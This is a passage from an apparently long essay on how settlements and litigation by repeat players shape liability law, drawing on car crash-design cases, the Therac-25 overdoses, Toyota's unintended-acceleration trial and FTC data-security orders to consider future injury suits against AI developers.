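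This can happen at summary judgment, for example. When the employer wins, the judge typically explains why and the case ends, but when the employee defeats the motion, the employer has a strong reason to settle, and if it does, no court decides whether it broke the law. Albiston also explains how early opinions might influence later ones, so an early lean toward employers could persist. This matters for AI because the first few orders are likely to be the ones other judges read.

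However, judicial opinions don't show how strong the settled claims were. A run of employer victories could also mean that many employees had weak cases, or that judges were unsympathetic to the new right. The malpractice research in the previous section is better evidence because it covered settled claims too, and it found that claims involving a medical error were less likely to reach trial. But doctors have a reputation to protect and know more than their patients about what went wrong. As Klerman and Lee observe, either could explain why malpractice plaintiffs win few trials.

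The most direct test Klerman and Lee describe compared types of case by which side had more at stake. In types where the defendant had more at stake, plaintiffs' win rate at trial was 3.8 percent lower. Galanter's argument predicts a lower rate, but Klerman and Lee consider the evidence weak, and the effect is much smaller than in the worked example.

Figures that Galanter cites on the US government, perhaps the most experienced repeat player, also suggest a modest effect. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in about a tenth of the defeats the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Yet the government won only slightly more of the appeals it brought than appellants in general did, about 70 percent against about two-thirds. Its advantage was greater in cases that the other side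 had appealed, where it won 56 percent in the mid-1960s. Since the government had not chosen those cases, its expertise and its standing with the justices probably mattered more than its selectiveness.

In *A Classic at 25* (1999), Lempert went further and argued that nobody had yet shown that repeat play matters in litigation. That seems too strong given the malpractice and family-leave findings, which are evidence of a lean towards defendants. But those findings don't measure how large the lean is or prove that concern about later cases causes it.

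### Whether bad rules correct themselves

In 1977, the economists Paul Rubin and George Priest separately argued for a more hopeful theory, that people keep relitigating inefficient rules until courts change them. A rule is inefficient if its total cost to everyone affected is higher than that of some alternative. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998) reviews both arguments and what became of them.

In Rubin's version, only litigated cases can change the law. Suppose courts have adopted a rule that will cost a developer $100 million in future precautions and payments but save users $40 million. A users' organization sues under the rule, and the developer sees a 30 percent chance that the court will overturn it. Overturning it would gain the developer $100 million and lose the users $40 million, a joint gain of $60 million. A 30 percent chance of that gain is worth $18 million, far more than the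 $2 million the two sides would spend on a trial. Settling would leave the rule in place, so no settlement payment can make both sides better off than a trial, and they litigate.

If the rule instead costs the developer $40 million and saves users $100 million, a challenge would on average make the two sides jointly worse off, so they settle and the rule stays in place. Over many cases, litigants mostly challenge inefficient rules, even if judges ignore efficiency. Priest reached a similar result by arguing that inefficient rules raise the stakes of disputes and so make litigation more likely.

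On this theory, early rulings that favored AI developers would not last if they made the law inefficient. But the users' organization in the example cared about future cases, and most injured people do not. If only the developer has a stake in future cases, it will challenge any rule that costs it money, including good rules. In 1982, Jack Hirshleifer made the general criticism that the law could come to favor whichever side can most easily organize and pay for litigation. Rubin accepted in *Common Law and Statute Law* (1982) that parties with a continuing interest can shape the law in their favor whether or not the result is efficient. Landes and Posner added that a failed challenge may strengthen a bad precedent, which makes challenging it riskier. By 1998, Rubin conceded that these models had not explained why judge-made law would be efficient.

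The theory is also weaker in a new field, because relitigation can only correct a rule that exists, and a developer that settles every case that risks an adverse ruling may prevent courts from adopting one. Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that judges see a biased sample of possible cases and so cannot move the law towards efficiency even if they want to.

### When plaintiffs are repeat players too

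One-shotters can borrow the advantages of repeat players. Grossman and his co-authors describe how a lawyer who regularly handles similar claims, or an agency or advocacy group that supports a suit, can supply the experience and money that an individual lacks. The contingent fee, which pays the lawyer a share of any winnings, lets a client start a suit without money. Rubin and Martin Bailey concluded that plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for the shape of modern tort law, which is close to the opposite of what Galanter's argument would suggest.

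In the worked example, suppose that a law firm also represents everyone with a later claim, and that those clients would gain or lose exactly what the company would lose or gain. If the firm bargains for all of them, its minimum in the 50 percent case is

0.5 × (10 + 100) − 0.5 × 60 − 1 = $24 million.

The company will still pay up to $26 million, so the case settles for an amount within a narrow range. In the 20 percent case, the firm would want to drop the suit before it led to a bad ruling. The lean towards defendants disappears, but courts issue no extra rulings, because two equally matched repeat players who agree about the odds can always do better by settling.

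A real law firm cannot bargain for all its clients at once in this way. American professional rules leave the decision to settle with the client, so a lawyer who hopes to win a precedent for others may not turn down an offer that the family wants to accept. The firm may also need the fee. It has more freedom to choose which suit to file first and where, and it can reuse its experts and legal arguments. The American Bar Association's model rules also forbid a lawyer to agree, as part of a settlement, to stop representing other people with similar claims, which prevents a company from paying its most experienced opponent to stop bringing such cases.

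Advocacy groups can look for clients who also want a ruling, but they sometimes pay to avoid one. In 1989 a school board in Piscataway, New Jersey, had to lay off one of two equally senior teachers. It kept the Black teacher for the sake of diversity and dismissed Sharon Taxman, who was white. A federal appeals court ruled for Taxman in 1996, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Civil rights organizations feared a national ruling against affirmative action, so in 1997 a coalition of them agreed to pay most of a $433,500 settlement, which ended the case before the Supreme Court heard it.

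Some families want a public finding more than money. Galanter reported a survey that asked Detroit residents how they had wanted their most serious problem resolved. Only 4 percent of those with a problem over an expensive purchase wanted justice or the vindication of their rights, compared with 31 percent of those who had suffered discrimination. Parents who have lost a child may be more like the second group.

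Suppose the family in the 50 percent case values a judgment at $25 million, on top of any damages. If it values a judgment that much whether it wins or loses, the least it will accept to settle rises from $4 million to $29 million. The company will pay at most $26 million, so the case goes to trial. If the family values only a victory, its 50 percent chance of winning adds $12.5 million. That raises its minimum to $16.5 million, so the case can still settle.

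State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are the closest the public has to a repeat player. They hold a continuing office, can sue under consumer protection statutes without an injured client, and can seek changes in conduct as well as money. A ruling would help them in later enforcement, but they also have limited budgets and face elections, and a consent judgment lets them secure changes in conduct without the risk of losing. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest cigarette manufacturers for about $200 billion over 25 years instead of taking their claims to judgment.

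### Sealed files, erased rulings and private arbitration

Settlement can also keep facts from the next plaintiff. During discovery, judges often issue protective orders that stop the parties from sharing confidential documents, and a settlement may require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy their copies. The next plaintiff then has to request the same safety test results and may settle before getting them.

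In a 2004 study of about 289,000 federal civil cases, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than half of one percent. That figure is a poor measure of how common secrecy is, because most parties never file their agreement with the court. They keep it confidential by private contract, and nobody counts those contracts. The study also found that the complaint usually remained public, so outsiders could learn what the plaintiff had alleged but not what the defendant had paid.

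A company that has already lost may want to erase the ruling through vacatur, in which a court withdraws a judgment so that it no longer has legal force. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), a lender lost a bankruptcy dispute in the Ninth Circuit and persuaded the Supreme Court to hear its appeal. The two sides then settled, and the lender asked the justices to vacate the Ninth Circuit's decision. They unanimously refused. Justice Scalia wrote that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants" and that a settlement justifies vacatur only in exceptional circumstances, since the losing party has chosen to give up its appeal.

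The decision protects federal appellate opinions from being erased as part of a settlement, but trial judges have more freedom to withdraw their own orders. State rules vary. In 1992 California's supreme court told appeals courts to grant most joint requests to reverse a judgment after a settlement, but the legislature reversed that presumption in 1999. Rules against vacating decisions have no effect if the parties settle before the court has decided anything.

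An arbitration clause can keep a dispute out of court from the start. The customer agrees in advance to take any claim to a private arbitrator, usually by accepting the company's standard terms. Grossman and colleagues describe these clauses as a repeat player's device because the company writes the contract and can choose the procedure. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and don't bind later courts or arbitrators. Landes and Posner's argument applies especially strongly here, since the parties pay an arbitrator to resolve their dispute, not to create a rule for later cases.

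Many arbitration clauses also ban class actions, and few people bring small claims alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported in 2015 that consumers and companies filed only about 600 individual cases a year with the main arbitration provider across six large markets for financial products. Injury claims against AI developers are harder to force into arbitration, because a bystander has not accepted any terms and a child can usually cancel a contract. But an adult user who is harmed by a chatbot's advice may be bound by the clause.

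### Fiss's objection to settlement and the replies

The Yale law professor Owen Fiss made the best-known case against encouraging settlement in *Against Settlement* (1984), where he compared settlement to plea bargaining. He argued that a poorer party may accept too little because it needs the money at once or cannot afford to continue, and that someone who settles for a group may lack real authority to speak for its members. If a judge later has to enforce or change a consent judgment, the judge has no trial findings to rely on. Fiss also thought that a court's job is to interpret and enforce public values, which it cannot do if the parties settle first.

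His concern for poor plaintiffs and his concern for public rulings can lead to different judgments of the same settlement. In the worked example, the family does not accept too little, because the company is willing to pay $20 million to avoid a ruling. A generous settlement like this therefore resolves his first concern but makes the second more serious.

Carrie Menkel-Meadow replied in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995) that a lawsuit belongs first to the parties. They can agree to things a court may be unable to order, such as an apology, and it is hard to ask a grieving family to spend years in litigation for the benefit of strangers. Samuel Issacharoff and Robert Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement* (2009), defended settlements that resolve many similar claims at once, because trying each one would leave many people waiting for compensation. Both replies are strongest where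 the law is already clear and another judicial opinion would add little, as in an ordinary car crash. They are weaker for the first suits over a new technology, when the parties have few rulings to guide their negotiations.

In *Law in the Shadow of Bargaining* (2010), Ben Depoorter argued that settlements can influence the law because lawyers and journalists spread news of them and later litigants use them as benchmarks. A payment on a novel claim encourages other lawyers to bring the same claim, and may gradually make it seem normal to courts. The settlements that attract attention tend to be large or unusual, so this influence could favor plaintiffs and partly offset the tendency of rulings to favor defendants. Car accident lawyers had earlier told Galanter that settlements had a kind of precedent value.

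Depoorter's argument depends on what outsiders can learn from a settlement. Google and Character.AI settled without disclosing terms, so other developers could see that the companies preferred to end the suits, but not what they paid or which missing safeguard worried them most.

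## Crash design, the Therac-25 and Toyota's throttle software

Most car accident claims settled in the 1960s, as they do today, but American courts still created a new duty of care for car manufacturers that decade. People have sued and settled over injuries from faulty software since the 1980s, but courts have issued very few rulings on how carefully a company must write and test its code. The car cases suggest that settlement alone doesn't prevent courts from making rules.

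### How courts came to require safer crash design

In the early twentieth century, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct buyers, a limit lawyers call privity. Car companies sold to dealers, so the limit protected them from claims by most of the people who used their cars. New York's highest court removed that protection in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). MacPherson was in his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. In an opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, the court held that Buick owed a duty to people other than the immediate purchaser.

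After *MacPherson*, courts regularly held manufacturers liable for careless construction that caused accidents. Appeals courts took another fifty years to decide whether a manufacturer also had to protect people in accidents the car had not caused. Many injuries in such accidents come from a "second collision," when the occupant hits the inside of the car.

Roy Evans died after another vehicle hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon at an intersection. His family argued that General Motors should have used a frame with side rails instead of an X-shaped one that left the sides weaker. In the Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three judges held that the company had no such duty. They reasoned that the intended purpose of a car does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them, and that any requirement to build safer cars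 should come from a legislature. Federal trial judges took the same view in rejecting claims in Ohio over a Corvair that caught fire on impact and in Texas over a Chrysler that had allegedly split in two.

The same appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled for General Motors again the next year in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967). Philip Schemel was riding in a car when a speeding Chevrolet hit it from behind. He settled with the driver's insurer, then sued General Motors over the Chevrolet's design. His case shows that one accident can lead to both a settlement and an appellate opinion if the injured person has a claim against more than one defendant.

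Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. The car's solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires, so it took the first force of the crash and carried it towards the driver. Larsen claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the accident. General Motors replied that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer in a collision. The trial judge agreed and granted the company summary judgment.

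The Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. They wrote that a company that knows this cannot treat collisions as outside the intended use of its product. They agreed that manufacturers don't have to build a car that is accident-proof or floats on water, but held that they must take reasonable care not to expose occupants to an unreasonable risk of injury in a crash.

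The manufacturer pays only for the harm its design added. If a crash would have caused $50,000 in damages in a well-designed car, but a dangerous steering column raised the figure to $400,000, the manufacturer would owe $350,000. General Motors objected that juries would struggle to separate the two amounts, and the judges answered that juries already divide damages in other cases.

The company also argued that safety standards should come from the vehicle safety act that Congress had passed in 1966. The judges pointed to a clause in the act under which complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from common law liability. They treated the act as a supplement to negligence law.

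*Larsen* established a duty but did not decide whether the design of the Corvair's steering column breached it. The Eighth Circuit assumed for the appeal that the design was defective and sent the case back to the trial court. In a footnote, the court described the test for unreasonable danger in much the same terms as Learned Hand's formula.

### How *Larsen* spread

The Eighth Circuit decided *Larsen* under Michigan law, so courts applying other states' law did not have to follow it. New York's highest court followed it in 1973, even though the *Evans* majority had relied on an earlier New York case. Maryland and Nebraska recognized similar duties in 1974, and Florida did so in 1976. The Fourth Circuit limited *Larsen* in a 1974 case about a Volkswagen van. It found no binding Virginia precedent and held that a court has to judge a vehicle's safety in light of its type and purpose.

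Companies could still win under the new rule. In *Wooten v. White Trucks*, a jury found for a truck manufacturer after its engineers testified that its cabs were as safe as any of their type in the industry. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1975 and called it "ironic" that federal cases were setting the limits of a theory that belonged to state law. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), the Seventh Circuit abandoned the position it had taken in *Evans*. The legal database vLex now lists 325 cases that cite the Eighth Circuit's opinion.

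In both *Evans* and *Larsen*, the injured side had lost in the trial court and could appeal at once. Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so the appeals judges could answer it without a trial or expert evidence on steering columns. General Motors could have tried to pay Larsen to drop his appeal, but it had good reason to expect another win because *Evans* had been decided in its favor. It was playing for rules, in Galanter's sense, and lost. A repeat player can choose which cases to fight, but has less control over which losing plaintiffs appeal and none over how the judges rule.

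Meanwhile, insurers were settling ordinary car accident claims in enormous numbers. *Settled Out of Court* (1970), by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, is a study of the insurance adjusters who handled them. Under negligence law, fault depended on whether each driver had taken reasonable care in the circumstances, but adjusters had too many files to investigate that fully, so they relied on simple rules. They blamed any driver who hit another car from behind, ran a stop sign or turned left across oncoming traffic. They often valued pain and suffering by multiplying the medical bills. In many states at the time, a claimant who had been even slightly careless was legally entitled to nothing, but adjusters often paid such people a reduced amount.

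Ross's book shows that a few legal rules can guide a very large number of settlements, although the rules become cruder in practice. He studied careless driving rather than car design, so the book does not show how claims under *Larsen* settled.

Courts developed doctrine on car design despite a high settlement rate because there were so many accidents. The Eighth Circuit cited 1.8 million disabling injuries in motor vehicle accidents during 1965. If one in 100,000 had led to an appellate opinion on design, courts would have issued 18 such opinions. The real number would be much lower, since most of those injuries had nothing to do with a car's design, but courts needed only a handful of appeals to change the law.

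### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals installed five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents*.

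| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 rads, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | Severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died five months later |
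| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 rads | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, which had to pass through a metal target and a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a lethal dose. Similar machines had traditionally used electrical and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, replaced many of them with software checks, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*.

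In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but a programming error let it register changes only near the start of that period. Because she finished the correction within eight seconds, one part of the program set the beam for X-rays while another moved the turntable into position for electrons. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54," which the operator's instructions did not explain. Such interruptions were common and had always been harmless, so in the March accident she pressed a key to continue and gave the patient a second dose.

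A different error caused the 1987 overdose. A counter in the program went up by one every time the machine ran a setup test, and the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not at zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th test it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment.

The injured patients had strong evidence of carelessness. AECL's older Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Tyler deaths, but it had separate protective circuits, so the error only blew fuses. That comparison comes close to proving that a reasonable alternative design existed. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. Canada's radiation regulator asked the company in November 1985 to add an independent device to check the turntable's position, and a lawyer for the Hamilton clinic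 repeated the request in January 1986. AECL did not add one until after all three fatal overdoses.

No court used this evidence to explain what reasonable care required. Leveson and Turner report that the Marietta patient's lawsuit and the one over the 1987 death settled, and they mention no ruling on AECL's precautions in any of the cases. The lawsuits did reveal some facts. In one of the Tyler suits, AECL's quality control manager testified that the company had found problems with the cursor key in 1985 and thought it had fixed them. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so testimony like this became an important source for Leveson and Turner's article.

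But a lawsuit did not warn other hospitals in time. The Marietta patient sued in November 1985. Four months later, after the first accident at the Tyler hospital, its physicist asked AECL about earlier overdoses. By his account, the company told him it knew of none. The hospital put the machine back into service, and within days the machine gave another patient a fatal dose.

Regulators and users secured the changes that the courts did not order. In May 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective and required a plan to correct it. AECL revised the plan five times as the FDA, Canadian officials and the hospitals' physicists objected to it. The final version made more than 20 changes, including a circuit that cut off the beam after one abnormal pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable. The FDA also extended its procedures to cover software, and a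 1990 law required hospitals to report serious incidents with medical devices.

Leveson and Turner drew broader rules for engineers from the accidents. They argued that companies should never give software sole responsibility for safety, and should keep records that let investigators trace a failure. Those rules became well known among engineers, and a court could use them as evidence of good practice. But they are professional advice, so a company that ignores them is not automatically negligent.

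### The *Bookout* trial

In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and crashed as she was leaving an Oklahoma highway. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, arguing that faulty software had opened the throttle, which controls engine power. Toyota began recalling millions of vehicles over unintended acceleration in 2009, but it blamed floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal.

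The plaintiffs relied on two software experts. Michael Barr, who had examined Toyota's source code, testified that several faults could have caused the acceleration. His team had found a malfunction in the main processor that could open the throttle without any action by the driver, and the car's safety systems would not reliably detect it. NASA engineers had earlier looked for such a fault without finding one. According to the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2013), both experts concluded that the system was defective because of errors in the code and gaps in its fail-safes.

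On October 24, 2013, the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's family (Insurance Journal, 2013). It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others, which allowed the jury to award punitive damages, as KGOU's *Punitive Settlement Reached In Oklahoma Toyota Case* (2013) reported. The next day, before the jury had decided on punitive damages, the two sides announced a confidential settlement (Insurance Journal, 2013). According to the Press Herald, this was the first jury verdict against Toyota in an injury case over unintended acceleration.

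The jury could have added only $3 million at most, because Oklahoma capped punitive damages in a case like this at the amount of the compensatory award, as the Frenkel Firm, a law firm, noted on its blog. Toyota faced many similar claims, and the settlement ended any chance of an appellate ruling on the software evidence. The Frenkel Firm also wrote that Toyota had won three earlier acceleration suits in which nobody testified about software defects. This fits the account of a repeat player that fights weak claims and settles strong ones, but Toyota may also have wanted to avoid the publicity of a punitive award.

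Lawyers with other claims against Toyota immediately began studying Barr's testimony. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) quoted a commentator who expected the company to consider a mass settlement. Toyota later settled roughly 500 claims over deaths and injuries that plaintiffs blamed on defective vehicle design. In March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation over misleading statements about floor mats and pedals, not software.

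The *Bookout* jury gave no reasons, so its verdict does not show which alleged fault it accepted or what Toyota should have done differently. Earlier that month, a federal judge in California had allowed a design claim over another Camry to go to trial even though the plaintiff could not identify the exact software error. That ruling could help plaintiffs in later suits over complex software, but other courts need not follow it, and it gives little guidance on which safeguards a careful programmer would include.

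### Whether software cases were too few or too technical

There may have been so few software injury cases that courts would have made little law even without settlements. That is probably true of the Therac-25, since six overdoses could have led to only a few appeals at most, but it is less clear for Toyota. If each of the 500 claims against Toyota had an independent 1 percent chance of leading to an appellate opinion, the chance of getting none was less than 1 percent. At 0.1 percent per claim, it was about 61 percent. But the outcomes were not independent, because Toyota could decide to settle the claims together. This made a ruling less likely than if the same number of claims had been spread across many defendants.

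Technical difficulty can defeat a plaintiff, especially one who cannot afford good experts, but it does not prevent courts from deciding cases like these. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites three appellate cases over physical injuries from faulty software. They involved a truck that stalled in an intersection (Alabama, 1992), a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart (Washington, 2009) and a baby monitor whose alarm allegedly failed before a child's death (South Carolina, 2012). The South Carolina court ruled for the manufacturer because the family's expert evidence on "complex issues of computer science" was inadequate, but it accepted that a similar claim with better evidence could succeed.

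Complex software can make jury decisions less reliable. An engineer who reviewed the *Bookout* transcript argued in 2016 that the technical claims that persuaded the jury did not withstand scrutiny. Car manufacturers hired his company after his review, so he is not neutral, but an appeal could have tested the evidence. Some software cases, however, depend on facts that a jury can easily understand. A jury could understand, without following the Therac-25's code, that an older machine with the same error had a circuit that protected its patients.

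Musser better explains the lack of liability for software in general. Most software failures cause only financial losses, such as the cost of a business shutdown, and the economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for those. The rule varies by state, but software companies also limit their liability by contract, and courts routinely enforce those terms. Courts therefore did develop law on software, but much of it relieves developers of a duty without deciding what precautions are reasonable.

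For physical injuries, *MacPherson* and *Larsen* had already established the basic duty, so the remaining question in the Therac-25 and Toyota cases was whether the company had taken enough care. Answering that takes far more evidence than the duty question in *Larsen* did, which gives a defendant more time to settle before a court rules. Suits over AI raise both kinds of question. On this evidence, courts are more likely to decide whether a developer owes a duty than how much testing is enough.

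In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi (2019) proposes applying *Larsen* to software in machines that can injure people. He argues that some software failures are as inevitable as car crashes, so courts should ask whether the manufacturer used adequate methods to limit the harm when code fails, rather than demand perfect code. The Therac-20's protective circuits would meet that test, and the Therac-25's reliance on software checks probably would not. The test would also give courts a narrower question than whether the whole program was reasonably safe.

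AI developers may not face the same standard as other programmers. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi favors strict liability for AI in the near term, partly because society does not yet depend on AI. Later, he would have courts apply ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on basic standards, and a professional standard based on customary practice where they do not. Under the professional standard, *The T. J. Hooper* would not apply, so a jury could not reject the custom of a whole industry.

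The European Union has answered part of the question by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product and makes producers strictly liable for defects (Lubin 2025, *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*). The rules apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. European courts will not need a case like *MacPherson* to decide whether an injured person can sue a software producer, but they will still need disputes to work out when software is defective.

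## Data breaches: security duties written in settlements

Programmers learned little about reasonable care from the Therac-25 and Toyota settlements. Companies that hold personal data have learned much more from settlements over lax security, because they often settled with a federal agency that published its accusations along with the terms.

That agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. Congress has passed security rules for some kinds of data, such as health and financial records, but none for companies in general. The FTC could in theory write general rules, but Szoka (2014) recounts that it abandoned its broad rulemaking power after Congress added procedural safeguards in 1980. It brought individual cases instead.

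At first the Federal Trade Commission mostly accused companies of deception, for promising to keep data secure and failing to do so. From 2005 it also argued that poor security could itself be unfair. By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

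A company facing an FTC complaint can fight it before an administrative judge or in federal court. It can instead settle by signing a consent order, without admitting liability, and give up its right to judicial review. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, reviewed 154 of the agency's privacy complaints, including those about security, and found that all but six came with a settlement. Only one of the agency's privacy cases had produced a judicial opinion.

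Most of the companies paid nothing, so they had little to gain from expensive litigation. The main burden was supervision, since 86 of the 154 orders had 20-year terms.

### Orders that lawyers read like case law

Solove and Hartzog argue that these settlements work much like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Legally, a consent order is closer to a contract between the company and the agency. But the FTC publishes each complaint and order, and lawyers use them to advise other clients.

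Their evidence comes largely from people who worked with the orders. Chris Wolf, who led a large law firm's privacy practice, told them that he read every new order at once and that lawyers followed FTC settlements as they would follow cases interpreting a statute. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, said staff cited earlier complaints and orders as precedent in internal memos proposing new cases. Joel Winston, who spent three decades at the agency, was surprised after he left by how closely businesses and their lawyers studied each settlement. These few interviews with specialists don't show how an ordinary company behaved.

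Solove and Hartzog also listed the security failures that the FTC had alleged, such as storing data in plain text, keeping it after it was no longer needed, leaving known flaws unrepaired and failing to train staff. The list was more detailed than anything a court had produced, with seven entries on passwords alone, including a failure to lock out users after repeated wrong guesses.

The phone maker HTC America signed a typical order in 2013. The FTC had accused it of failing to train its engineers in security, test its software adequately or give outside researchers a way to report flaws. HTC had to release patches for the flaws and set up a written "comprehensive security program." The program's safeguards had to suit the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data and phone functions. Every two years for 20 years, an independent professional had to describe the safeguards,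 explain how they met or exceeded the order's requirements, and certify that they were effective.

An engineer at another company could learn more from the complaint than from the order. The complaint identified particular omissions, while the order, apart from the patches, mostly required HTC to have a suitable program without specifying what would count as suitable.

Critics thought even the complaints gave too little guidance. Michael Scott, a law professor, wrote that the FTC seemed to file its unfairness cases at random and without warning. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek called the "common law method" a failure and wanted formal guidelines, according to PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*. They were writing about the agency's competition cases, where it enforces a similarly vague ban. Solove and Hartzog replied that the security complaints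 were consistent and grew more specific over time, as negligence rulings do.

I think a more serious weakness is that nobody tested the accusations. Wolf conceded that companies often settled to avoid publicity even when they might have won. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that staff would not bring a case if the company had an argument that its security was reasonable. The FTC therefore avoided the close cases that Priest and Klein expected to reach judgment, and its complaints identified plainly inadequate security without showing how much security was enough.

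### *Wyndham* and the question it left open

The hotel company Wyndham was the first to litigate an FTC cybersecurity case instead of settling, according to Hogan Lovells' *Analysis of FTC v. Wyndham*. The FTC had been bringing such cases for years by then, and it had brought more than 50 by August 2015 (*Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority*, 2015).

Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros," the name of the company that developed the system. The trial judge refused Wyndham's request to dismiss the case, but the judge and the appeals court let it appeal two legal questions immediately.

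The Third Circuit held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) that the FTC could treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice. Wyndham had argued that this would let the agency sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped, roughly the number of consumers whose payment card data hackers stole from Wyndham.

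Wyndham also argued that it had no fair notice of which precautions the law required. The court answered that the statute requires a company to weigh the probability and size of the harm to consumers at its current level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. This test is close to Learned Hand's formula. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline but thought that a company hacked three times could have foreseen that its security might fail the test.

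The opinion gives Solove and Hartzog only partial support. The judges agreed with Wyndham that the consent orders were "of little use" for working out what the statute required, because they admitted no liability and dealt with future conduct. But they thought the complaints could have helped. To show this, they compared the Wyndham complaint with an earlier one against CardSystems, a payment processor, and found a close match for every allegation in the earlier complaint. Some of the matches were:

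| FTC complaint against CardSystems (2006) | FTC complaint against Wyndham (2012) |
|---|---|
| Kept personal data in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Let hotels store card details in readable text |
| Did not use cheap, available defenses against well-known attacks | Did not watch for malware that hackers had already used against it |
| Did not require strong passwords | Let a hotel system keep its default password |
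| Did not limit access between its computers and the internet | Had no firewalls between the hotels, its own network and the internet |

However, the judges doubted that companies in 2008 knew they should read such documents. They asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult its complaints for guidance, and the agency's lawyers could offer no examples.

The Third Circuit set a binding precedent on the agency's authority but did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. Wyndham signed a consent order that December, so no court ever decided that question.

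### *LabMD* and orders to be "reasonable"

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005 its billing manager installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file with the names, Social Security numbers and medical information of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file and told LabMD about it, hoping to be hired (National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down*). The FTC later brought a case against LabMD. An administrative judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed him and issued an order against the company (Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018)).

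The order required LabMD to assess its risks, adopt reasonable safeguards, oversee its vendors and adjust its security program after testing it. HTC and many other companies had agreed to similar terms, but LabMD had not agreed to the order, so it could challenge it in court.

In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair. They objected that the order prohibited no particular practice and instead required the company to rebuild its security program to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness," in the words of Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court's complaint that the order contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished."

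Orrick's *The Devil Is in the Details* (2018) criticized the court for assuming an answer to the question that most needed one. The two sides had spent only six pages of their combined briefs on whether the order was too vague, but the court decided the case on that point. So even a company that fought to the end did not get a ruling on whether its precautions were adequate. According to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Overturns FTC LabMD Order*, people usually say that the cost of fighting the FTC put LabMD out of business. That may discourage other small companies from trying.

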